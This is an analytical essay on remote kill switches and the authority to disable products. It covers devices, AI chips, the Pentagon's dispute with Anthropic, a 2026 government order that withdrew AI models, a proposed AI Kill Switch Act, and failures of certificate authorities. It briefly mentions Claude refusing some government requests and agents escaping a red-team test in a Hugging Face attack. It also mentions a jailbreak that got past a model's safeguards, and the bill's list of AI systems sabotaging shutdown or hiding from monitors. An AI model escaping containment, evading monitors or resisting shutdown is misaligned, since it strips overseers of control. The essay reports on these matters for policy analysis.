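In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain used the term "tethered appliances" for products that their makers can change remotely and hardly anyone else can change. Zittrain's *The iPhone kill switch* (2008) treats a kill switch as just one use of the maker's power to reprogram a device.

Zittrain's main example was a patent dispute between TiVo, which made digital video recorders, and the satellite television company EchoStar. TiVo sued in 2004, and a Texas jury found that EchoStar's recorders infringed TiVo's patents. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording and playback in all but 192,708 of the infringing recorders it had placed with customers. The order covered millions of recorders, and their owners had no part in the lawsuit.

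Courts could already order the destruction of goods that infringe a patent or copyright, but officials usually seize them from warehouses, not from buyers' homes. EchoStar's recorders regularly checked a central server for new software, so EchoStar could have complied with the court's order by putting one update there. An appeal suspended the order, and the companies settled in 2011 before EchoStar had to carry it out. In 2001, another US court had ordered AOL to use an automatic update to remove a disputed music player from its customers' software when they went online.

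If a maker can connect to its products remotely, courts and governments can reach those products too by ordering the maker to use that connection, an order it couldn't obey otherwise.

A critic on the Technology Liberation Front blog replied that Zittrain had presented a false choice, since people can enjoy a TiVo or an iPhone and still use open computers and networks. That is a fair answer for someone deciding what to buy, but it would have been little help to EchoStar's customers, who had already paid.

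In *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2008) asked who would have the authority to limit other people's devices, how they would get it and what would stop them from abusing it. Microsoft had applied for a patent on devices that would obey broadcast orders, for example to turn off phones in hospitals or disable cameras in museums. Schneier pointed out that a burglar could use a "no photography" order to disable security cameras, and the police could use one to stop people from filming them.

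Schneier thought such authority was much easier to build into a closed system, such as a carmaker's own remote service, than into a system of devices from many makers. AI agents resemble the harder case. The purchasing agent described earlier, for example, depends on several companies, each with its own idea of who may order it to stop.

### Five cases

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers. A publisher had sold the books through Amazon's shop without holding the US rights. Amazon refunded customers, but one student was left with notes on a text he no longer had. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, apologised. The student sued, and Amazon settled by promising not to delete books from US customers' devices except in certain cases, such as a refund, malicious code or a court order. A bookshop that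 had mistakenly sold unauthorised paper copies might have owed the rights holder money, but it could not have removed the books from customers' homes.

Revolv sold a $300 smart-home hub with a promise of lifetime service. Nest, owned by Google, bought Revolv in 2014 and switched off the hub's server in May 2016, which made the hubs stop working entirely. Nest offered refunds, and the US Federal Trade Commission closed an inquiry without taking action. Running a server for a few old hubs costs money, and no company can guarantee that it will do so forever. Nest could have avoided the harm by releasing software that let the hubs work without its server.

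In Poland, a train maker's competitors seem to have been the target. In 2022 a railway company sent trains built by Newag to an independent workshop for maintenance, and afterwards they would not start. The workshop hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who reported finding code that locked a train if it had stood still for many days. Some versions checked the train's position against the coordinates of rival workshops. Newag denies planting the code and has sued the researchers. If the researchers are right, the software already contained the conditions for the lock, so nobody had to send a command, and disconnecting the trains from the internet would not have prevented it.

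In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, drove two electric buses, one from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL, into a mine to isolate them from outside signals and examine their connections. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network to install updates and diagnose faults, so in theory it could stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely. Ruter reported no case of Yutong misusing this access. Removing the Yutong bus's SIM card would end the access, but it would also end remote updates. Ruter planned instead to delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them.

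Many people welcomed the remote lock on farm machines stolen from Ukraine. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the lock had made the harvesters unusable, though they could still sell the parts.

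The lock is the same kind of tool that worries bus operators, but at Melitopol it helped the rightful owner against a thief. That suggests one answer to Schneier's question about authority, which is to let a maker lock a machine only when its owner asks. This rule would have protected the Kindle readers and still stopped the harvesters. But it would not stop an owner who is using the machine to do harm, and with AI the owner is often the person a shutdown is meant to stop.

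### Kill switches in AI chips

Nvidia, which makes most of the processors used for advanced AI, also objected to remote disabling without the owner's consent. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches into chips. He considered a phone's remote-wipe feature acceptable because it is software that the owner controls. A hardware switch, he argued, would be a permanent weakness outside the owner's control, and any attacker who learned to use it could disable computers that hospitals and banks rely on.

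Reber cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government design for encrypting telephone calls that let officials decrypt them. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to speak up, since even an unfounded suspicion of a remote switch can reduce a chipmaker's sales. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market.

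The best-known proposal for a shutdown mechanism in AI chips came in 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation. Under its scheme, a chip would run only with a valid "operating licence". According to Axios, CNAS believes versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. CNAS also wants the countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips to coordinate so that every such chip has the mechanism.

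Supporters reply that a licence check isn't a backdoor, because buyers would know about it and the chip could verify a signed licence without revealing what its owner was computing. This deals with secret access and spying, but whoever signs the licences could still halt every chip that needs one, by mistake or under pressure. An attacker who took over the signing system could halt them too. The coordination that CNAS wants would increase this danger. Smugglers would buy any good chips that had no licence check, but if all good chips had one, an innocent company that lost its licence would have no alternative.

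Some controls can help enforce export rules without being able to disable a product. A bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would require exported AI chips to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that returns after 10 milliseconds must come from a chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The reply might show that a chip sold to one country is now in another, and officials could then investigate the buyer. An investigation is slower than switching the chip off, and a smuggler may keep using it in the meantime, but a false reading leads to an inquiry instead of shutting down a data centre.

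### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic argued in court about whether a maker could disable an AI model it had already delivered. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

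On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". The government explained to a California court that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change how the model behaved, even during a military operation, if the company felt that the military was crossing its red lines (AFP, *Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military, US govt says*, 2026).

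In April Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. The evidence supports the company. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor.

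Anthropic hosts Claude for its commercial customers but hands Claude Gov over to the Pentagon or a defence contractor, which runs the model.

| What Anthropic can do | Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes, in real time | No, it cannot see the prompts or the risk scores that the software records |
| Block a harmful request | Yes, in some instances | No |
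| Shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Change the model | Yes, by replacing it | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first |
| Train restrictions into the model | Yes | Yes, before delivery |

A model can still be shut down centrally after its maker hands it over. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that run the model for it can halt it, but Anthropic has no switch to use or lose control of. A court or government that wanted to stop a delivered model would have to order whoever was running it, not its maker, to do so.

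The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance remained in Anthropic's contracts, but the company could not enforce them technically. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objects to a supplier holding even a contractual "private veto over lawful operations". A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had wanted the military to phone in real time to request an exception. Such a rule could delay an operation if commanders obeyed the contract, but Anthropic could not stop them from going ahead without calling.

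### Restrictions built in before delivery

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), issued on 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. Their argument was based on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once prevented the model from doing what government users asked. It did not depend on a remote switch. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate the model's design to block tasks the military considered necessary.

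Newag's trains are the closest comparison, if Dragon Sector is right about them. A maker can build a condition into a product before delivery that disables it later without any connection. Such a condition may be harder to find in an AI model than in a train. Dragon Sector could read the train's code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

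However, every large model is a black box, and the government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The Pentagon could test each version before using it, and did not explain in its records why that would be insufficient. Tests would probably reveal whether a model often refuses military tasks. They might miss a restriction that takes effect only in a rare situation, but switching suppliers would not remove that problem.

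The best-documented refusals also had an innocent explanation. In 2025 Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone at the agency suspected sabotage.

The Washington majority put more weight on a question that an Anthropic executive had raised about Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The judges said the question left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin noted that Anthropic had taken no known step to stop that use, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

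Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She and the Washington judges applied different laws, which may partly explain their opposite results. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate one. The broader wording more easily includes an American supplier that openly restricts its product.

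On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

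## Government orders to switch off AI models

Anthropic has no way to switch off the Claude models it delivers to the Pentagon, but in June 2026 a US government order led it to withdraw two of its commercial models from every customer.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked dangerous requests to Fable 5, the public version. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners who used it to defend software.

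Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening. It left its other models running.

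Researchers signed open letters asking for the models back, and on 18 June a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives demanded the legal justification for the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

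### The disputed evidence

The government has not published the letter, which Anthropic said gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes the fullest account of the government's case, from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work.

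Anthropic first described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and at least eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

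If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models, so others can test them. The government has published nothing comparable. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. None of this rules out a worse jailbreak that nobody had reported, and Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

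As written, the order also did not fully address the danger Sacks described, because it would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5, and a jailbreak works equally well for them. In practice it covered them too, but only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

### The legal basis

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the order had a plausible legal basis. Commerce was probably relying on the Export Administration Regulations, which control technology as well as goods. They treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight, without public consultation, by sending an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict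 access to an AI model.

Whether those rules reach that far depends on what the company is exporting. They could most clearly cover the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees, perhaps including the people needed to fix the jailbreak. The rules might also cover some of the model's answers, since they extend to information needed to develop or use controlled items such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but most questions people ask a model don't involve cyberattacks.

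The order apparently went further and covered all use. US export law has not traditionally treated foreign use of online software as an export, and in January the House passed a bill to change that. Rozenshtein concluded that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

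An executive order on AI signed earlier that month expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The government can also informally ask a company to hold a model back, and a company that agrees has no order to appeal against. Perez notes that in June OpenAI protested but delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under a voluntary agreement.

### What happened to customers

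Programs that relied on Fable 5 began to receive "404" (not found) errors, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Agents with no backup model were stuck. The site advised developers to switch to one of Anthropic's older models and to name it explicitly, so that an automatic fallback did not send work to a model they had not budgeted for.

Reports from the time describe errors and hurried switching to other models, but do not estimate the losses. These were probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few businesses could have built much on it. The same order would do far more harm if companies had been using the model for a year.

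Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. After the first week, subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

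### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

A stop can be only as narrow as the controls used to carry it out. Commerce could define its target in a few words, but Anthropic's software could sort users only by the information Anthropic had about them, and an email address or a payment card doesn't establish citizenship. The registrar in the itch.io case had the same problem.

By contrast, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to organisations the government had approved. It already knew which of its partners these were, so it could let them back in without reopening the model to anyone else. The new classifier was narrower still, since it blocked only one kind of request, but it did not yet exist on the evening of 12 June.

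Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, suggests that AI companies and their customers consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would have let Americans keep both models in June, but they would also require Anthropic to collect identity documents from a very large number of people. They would also make the next such order easier to issue, since a government gives up less when its own citizens keep their access.

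### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that in June Washington had used "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The details below come from U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the 13 July draft that Lieu's office released.

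The bill applies to AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers any company that offers such a system, or a product that incorporates one, as a service it runs for others, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the definition excludes new models such as Fable 5, which went on sale in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could change this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

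DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a single account or a "use pattern". Suspending a use pattern is the most useful of these for keeping a stop narrow, since Anthropic's new classifier did much the same thing.

**What triggers an order.** The Secretary of Homeland Security may act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

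- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The last category has no minimum level of harm, so an agent that loosened one of its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify even if it caused no harm. However, the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident had happened. Lieu describes the power as covering models that pose a catastrophic risk, but under this draft a risk alone would not be enough.

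None of the four covers events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside such a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. DHS could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out. The June jailbreak fits the four even less well, since nobody reported deaths, sabotage or a model pursuing its own goals. Yet the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both events.

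Lieu says the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. The draft, however, directs DHS only to consider requiring a series of milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. An emergency order must be "proportionate", but the Secretary does not have to try a milder step first.

**Critical infrastructure.** When DHS writes the rules, it must consider whether a measure could disrupt services such as power or hospitals. The clause on emergency orders does not repeat this duty, although the proportionality requirement might lead a careful Secretary to consider such disruption anyway.

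After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS then verifies compliance and reports to Congress. Fines are up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher maximum, fines would reach $500 million, the draft's revenue threshold for companies, in 25 days. The draft sets no date or test for ending an order.

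**Appeals.** The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. US appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the draft doesn't remove that power. Customers who depend on the model can't appeal the order themselves.

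The draft includes no procedure for companies to verify that an order comes from the Secretary, and no requirement to secure the shutdown mechanism against attack. Within 180 days, DHS must publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems, and these could cover both verification and security.

### The arguments over the bill

Lieu wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," and the confusion in June supports his point. His office also points out that no law requires the makers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. It cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring one. The poll is less informative about voters' views on the more contested part of the bill, which lets the government decide when to intervene.

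Lieu compares the power to recalls of contaminated food and unsafe cars. These are fair precedents for giving an agency authority over a product already on sale, but recalls take effect much more slowly. A recalled car usually stays on the road until its owner takes it to a garage, so a mistaken recall does limited damage before somebody corrects it. An order to withdraw a hosted model can affect every user the same evening.

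The opposite fear is that a compulsory switch would itself become a target. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) states the most extreme form of this fear in its headline. The more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on a model, the more an enemy would gain from switching it off. Nvidia's security chief made the same argument against switches in chips. The argument is stronger there because the switch would have to be added to the hardware, whereas a company that hosts a model can always turn it off, as Anthropic did in June with no kill-switch law in place.

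H.R. 9917 would give outsiders a new way to trigger a shutdown, by forging a government order. Like a web host that receives a takedown notice, the company would have more to fear from ignoring a real order, which carries a fine of $20 million a day, than from obeying a false one, which carries no penalty. It could still safely spend an hour checking, since DHS must hold a hearing before it fines anyone and must take good faith into account. Requiring DHS to sign its orders digitally, and the company to confirm them through a contact it already has, would stop most forgeries with little effort, but it would not prevent genuine orders given for bad reasons.

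That second danger worries people who think the government needs such a power. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive said the government should be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The order came while Anthropic was fighting its exclusion from Pentagon work, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who serve under the same president, but it does not require an outside assessment.

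Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is misdirected. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports his view that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against his claim about what AI systems can do, but his case for monitoring is stronger. The Secretary can order a stop only after someone has noticed a problem, and H.R. 9917 gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

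### Prospects in Congress

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wants it passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump has threatened to veto the bills they pass.

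A milder Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in advanced models but leave its use to the companies. Its author, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy, asked the Senate on 16 September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and fellow Republican Rand Paul did. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. The thresholds in H.R. 9917 would exempt most such software, though perhaps not a very large medical company's product that runs on a frontier model.

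Kennedy told reporters that his party had "no appetite" for AI legislation (Fox News, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). He had already said that it would probably be impossible to pass an AI bill before January (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the US standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, and revoking their access. It has attracted less attention than the kill-switch bills, but it deals more directly with what went wrong in June, because an official who knows which agents belong to whom can order a narrower shutdown.

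### Stop laws elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. This is mainly a design rule, and the people who oversee the system press the button. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services.

| Measure | Who decides to stop | What justifies a stop | Status |
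|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | The department | A security concern it did not publish | Lifted after 18 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Left to the company | Blocked in the Senate |
| EU AI Act | The people overseeing the system | Not specified in detail | Enacted |

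These laws are unusual in requiring a stop. American states mostly require AI companies to report, assess or disclose risks. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. Even the seven instruments in Perez's survey that have binding stopping requirements do not fully explain how the parties should coordinate a stop or what evidence they must preserve.

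Even the EU's wording leaves open when someone should press the button, what counts as a safe state and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Requiring a "safe state" is still better than requiring only a shutdown, because a sudden halt can do harm. The closest provision in H.R. 9917 is for DHS to consider moving dependent operations to a backup.

Perez would go further than any of these laws. He proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, emergency authority over the infrastructure that agents run on, and access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence that would justify a stop. H.R. 9917 targets companies that offer the largest models, so an agent that switched to a smaller firm's model would escape an order. An order to the agent's cloud host could still stop it, but cloud companies often can't see what each program on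 their machines is doing, so the order could be as broad as Google's suspension of Railway.

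## Authorities that issue and revoke certificates

If the services an agent deals with require a valid identity certificate, revoking that certificate can stop the agent even after it switches to another model. Whoever issues the certificates therefore controls a central shutdown mechanism. Websites have relied on certificate issuers since the 1990s, and those issuers' failures show what could go wrong with agents.

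### The chain of trust

A certificate authority is an organisation that issues certificates. When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends its certificate to the browser. Usually a root authority has signed a certificate for an intermediate authority, which has signed the bank's. The browser checks each signature in turn, and shows the page if every signature is valid and the chain ends at a root authority on a list that the browser's maker has built in.

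Each authority in the chain, as well as the browser maker, can also block access to the bank's website. The intermediate authority can revoke the bank's certificate, which affects only that site. The root can revoke the intermediate authority's certificate, which affects all of that authority's customers. The browser maker can remove the root from its list, which affects everyone below it. In each case the bank's servers keep running, but browsers turn visitors away. Once people refuse to deal with systems that nobody vouches for, whoever vouches for a system can disable it by ceasing to do so.

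### DigiNotar: an authority under an intruder's control

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, electronic signatures and government services. An intruder broke into its network in June 2011. The security company Fox-IT investigated, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry, and published its final findings in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

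The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June and reached the eight servers that managed its certificate authorities on 1 July. Those eight servers were in a highly secured room, but according to Fox-IT's interim findings in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), they all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device, which could not sign with a key until someone activated that key with a smartcard. The company had no record of when its staff had used the cards. But some of its certificate authorities had been publishing revocation lists automatically, signed with the same keys that signed certificates. Those keys must therefore have been active, and the intruder could use them without copying them.

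The first false certificate dates from 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after repairing a routine check that had stopped working. It revoked the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem, but it had missed at least one for Google's websites. In August somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google and intercept users' traffic. Requests to check whether the certificate was still valid came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which applied extra checks to certificates for Google's own sites.

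DigiNotar could not solve the problem by revoking only the false certificates, because it did not know how many there were. Fox-IT identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar's status server, which browsers query to check whether a certificate is still valid, also followed a standard under which it returned "good" for serial numbers it had no record of. On 1 September Fox-IT had DigiNotar change the server to return "revoked" for any serial number not on a list of valid certificates. But the intruder could have given a false certificate the serial number of a genuine one, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

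On the night of 2 September the Dutch government announced that it no longer trusted DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted it followed. This protected people from impostors but threatened legitimate services. DigiNotar had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, according to the IT magazine CIO. Officials could replace those on websites within days. Certificates for automatic exchanges between computers were harder to replace, because both ends had to change. The national vehicle registry, for example, needed the police, the insurers and every other connected organisation to switch at the same moment.

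DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reported that most government sites narrowly avoided a blackout. The government told citizens to go back to pen and paper for official business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Frantzen, a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, writes that ministers also suggested leniency for people who filed their taxes late as a result. Trains, banks and Schiphol airport were unaffected.

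The government also asked Microsoft to delay a Windows update that blocked every DigiNotar certificate. Microsoft held the update back in the Netherlands for a week, although Dutch users could install it themselves (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The delay left some of them exposed to false certificates for longer. Fox-IT found no evidence that anyone had misused the government's certificates, so the delay probably prevented more harm than it caused, but officials could not have known that when they asked for it. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, counts the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage among the weaknesses that turned the problem into a disaster.

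### Orange Spain: a hijacked account

In January 2024 an attacker took much of a mobile operator's network off the internet using only the operator's account at RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe. The attacker did not break into any certificate authority.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks. Each one announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and a dishonest or careless network can announce a block that belongs to someone else. To prevent this, the holder of a block can publish a signed statement, called a route origin authorisation, naming the network that may announce it. Other networks compare each announcement with these statements and reach one of three results:

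- **Unknown:** no authorisation covers the block, so they accept the announcement.
- **Valid:** at least one authorisation covers the block and matches the announcement, so they accept it.
- **Invalid:** one or more authorisations cover the block but none matches, so many networks discard the announcement.

Orange Spain's own account had never published an authorisation, so a large part of its address space was "unknown" and worked normally. On 3 January somebody logged in to the account with the password "ripeadmin", which had appeared in a public leak. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reconstructs what followed from archived records. At about 14:20 UTC the attacker published authorisations for two blocks of addresses, naming a network other than Orange's. Each block was a "/12", which fixes the first 12 of an address's 32 bits and so contains just over a million (2<sup>20</sup>)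 addresses. More than a thousand of Orange's announcements became invalid at once.

Orange's equipment was still working, but much of the internet had stopped sending traffic to it. *Signed but not secure* (benjojo, 2024) estimates that most of the company's more than nine million customers could not reach many websites for three to four hours. Engineers regained the account and published correct authorisations shortly before 18:00. Most networks took about another hour to restore the routes.

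A false authorisation caused the outage, not the revocation of a true one. Authorising one network to use a block implicitly bars every other network from using it, so anyone who can issue authorisations can also disable their rivals. An honest mistake can have the same effect. Orange's hurried repair authorised only the large blocks, which left over a thousand announcements of smaller blocks invalid until 8 January. Traffic still got through because the announcements of the large blocks were valid.

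A second login step would probably have kept the attacker out, but RIPE NCC did not require one. The day after the attack, its managing director urged members to turn it on and said the registry was looking at how to make it mandatory (Holen, 2024, *Security Breach*).

Danny Cooper and colleagues had examined a more serious danger in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (2013). The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) carries these authorisations. Its designers assumed that the authorities were honest and that attackers would be on the networks. Cooper and colleagues asked what would happen if an authority made mistakes, lost control of its keys or acted under a government's orders. They showed that, under certain conditions, an authority could disconnect its customer's customer without disconnecting any other network. It would reissue its direct customer's certificate without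 the target's addresses and republish whatever else depended on them. They also pointed out that authorities in one country hold this power over addresses used in others.

They found no setting that protected networks against both dishonest networks and dishonest authorities. If networks discard invalid announcements, a dishonest authority can take a victim offline. If they merely prefer valid announcements, the victim stays reachable, but a hijacker can announce a smaller block of addresses inside the victim's. Routers choose the most specific match, so traffic for that block goes to the hijacker.

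Amazon's cloud service normally discards invalid announcements, but it kept accepting them during the Orange outage, reportedly because its software makes an exception when discarding them would shift a large amount of traffic. benjojo advises others against copying this rule, which is complicated and, without constant testing, could let a real hijack through. Operators can also override individual authorisations on their own networks, which is safer but requires somebody at each network to notice the mistake.

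### DigiCert: harm from following the rules

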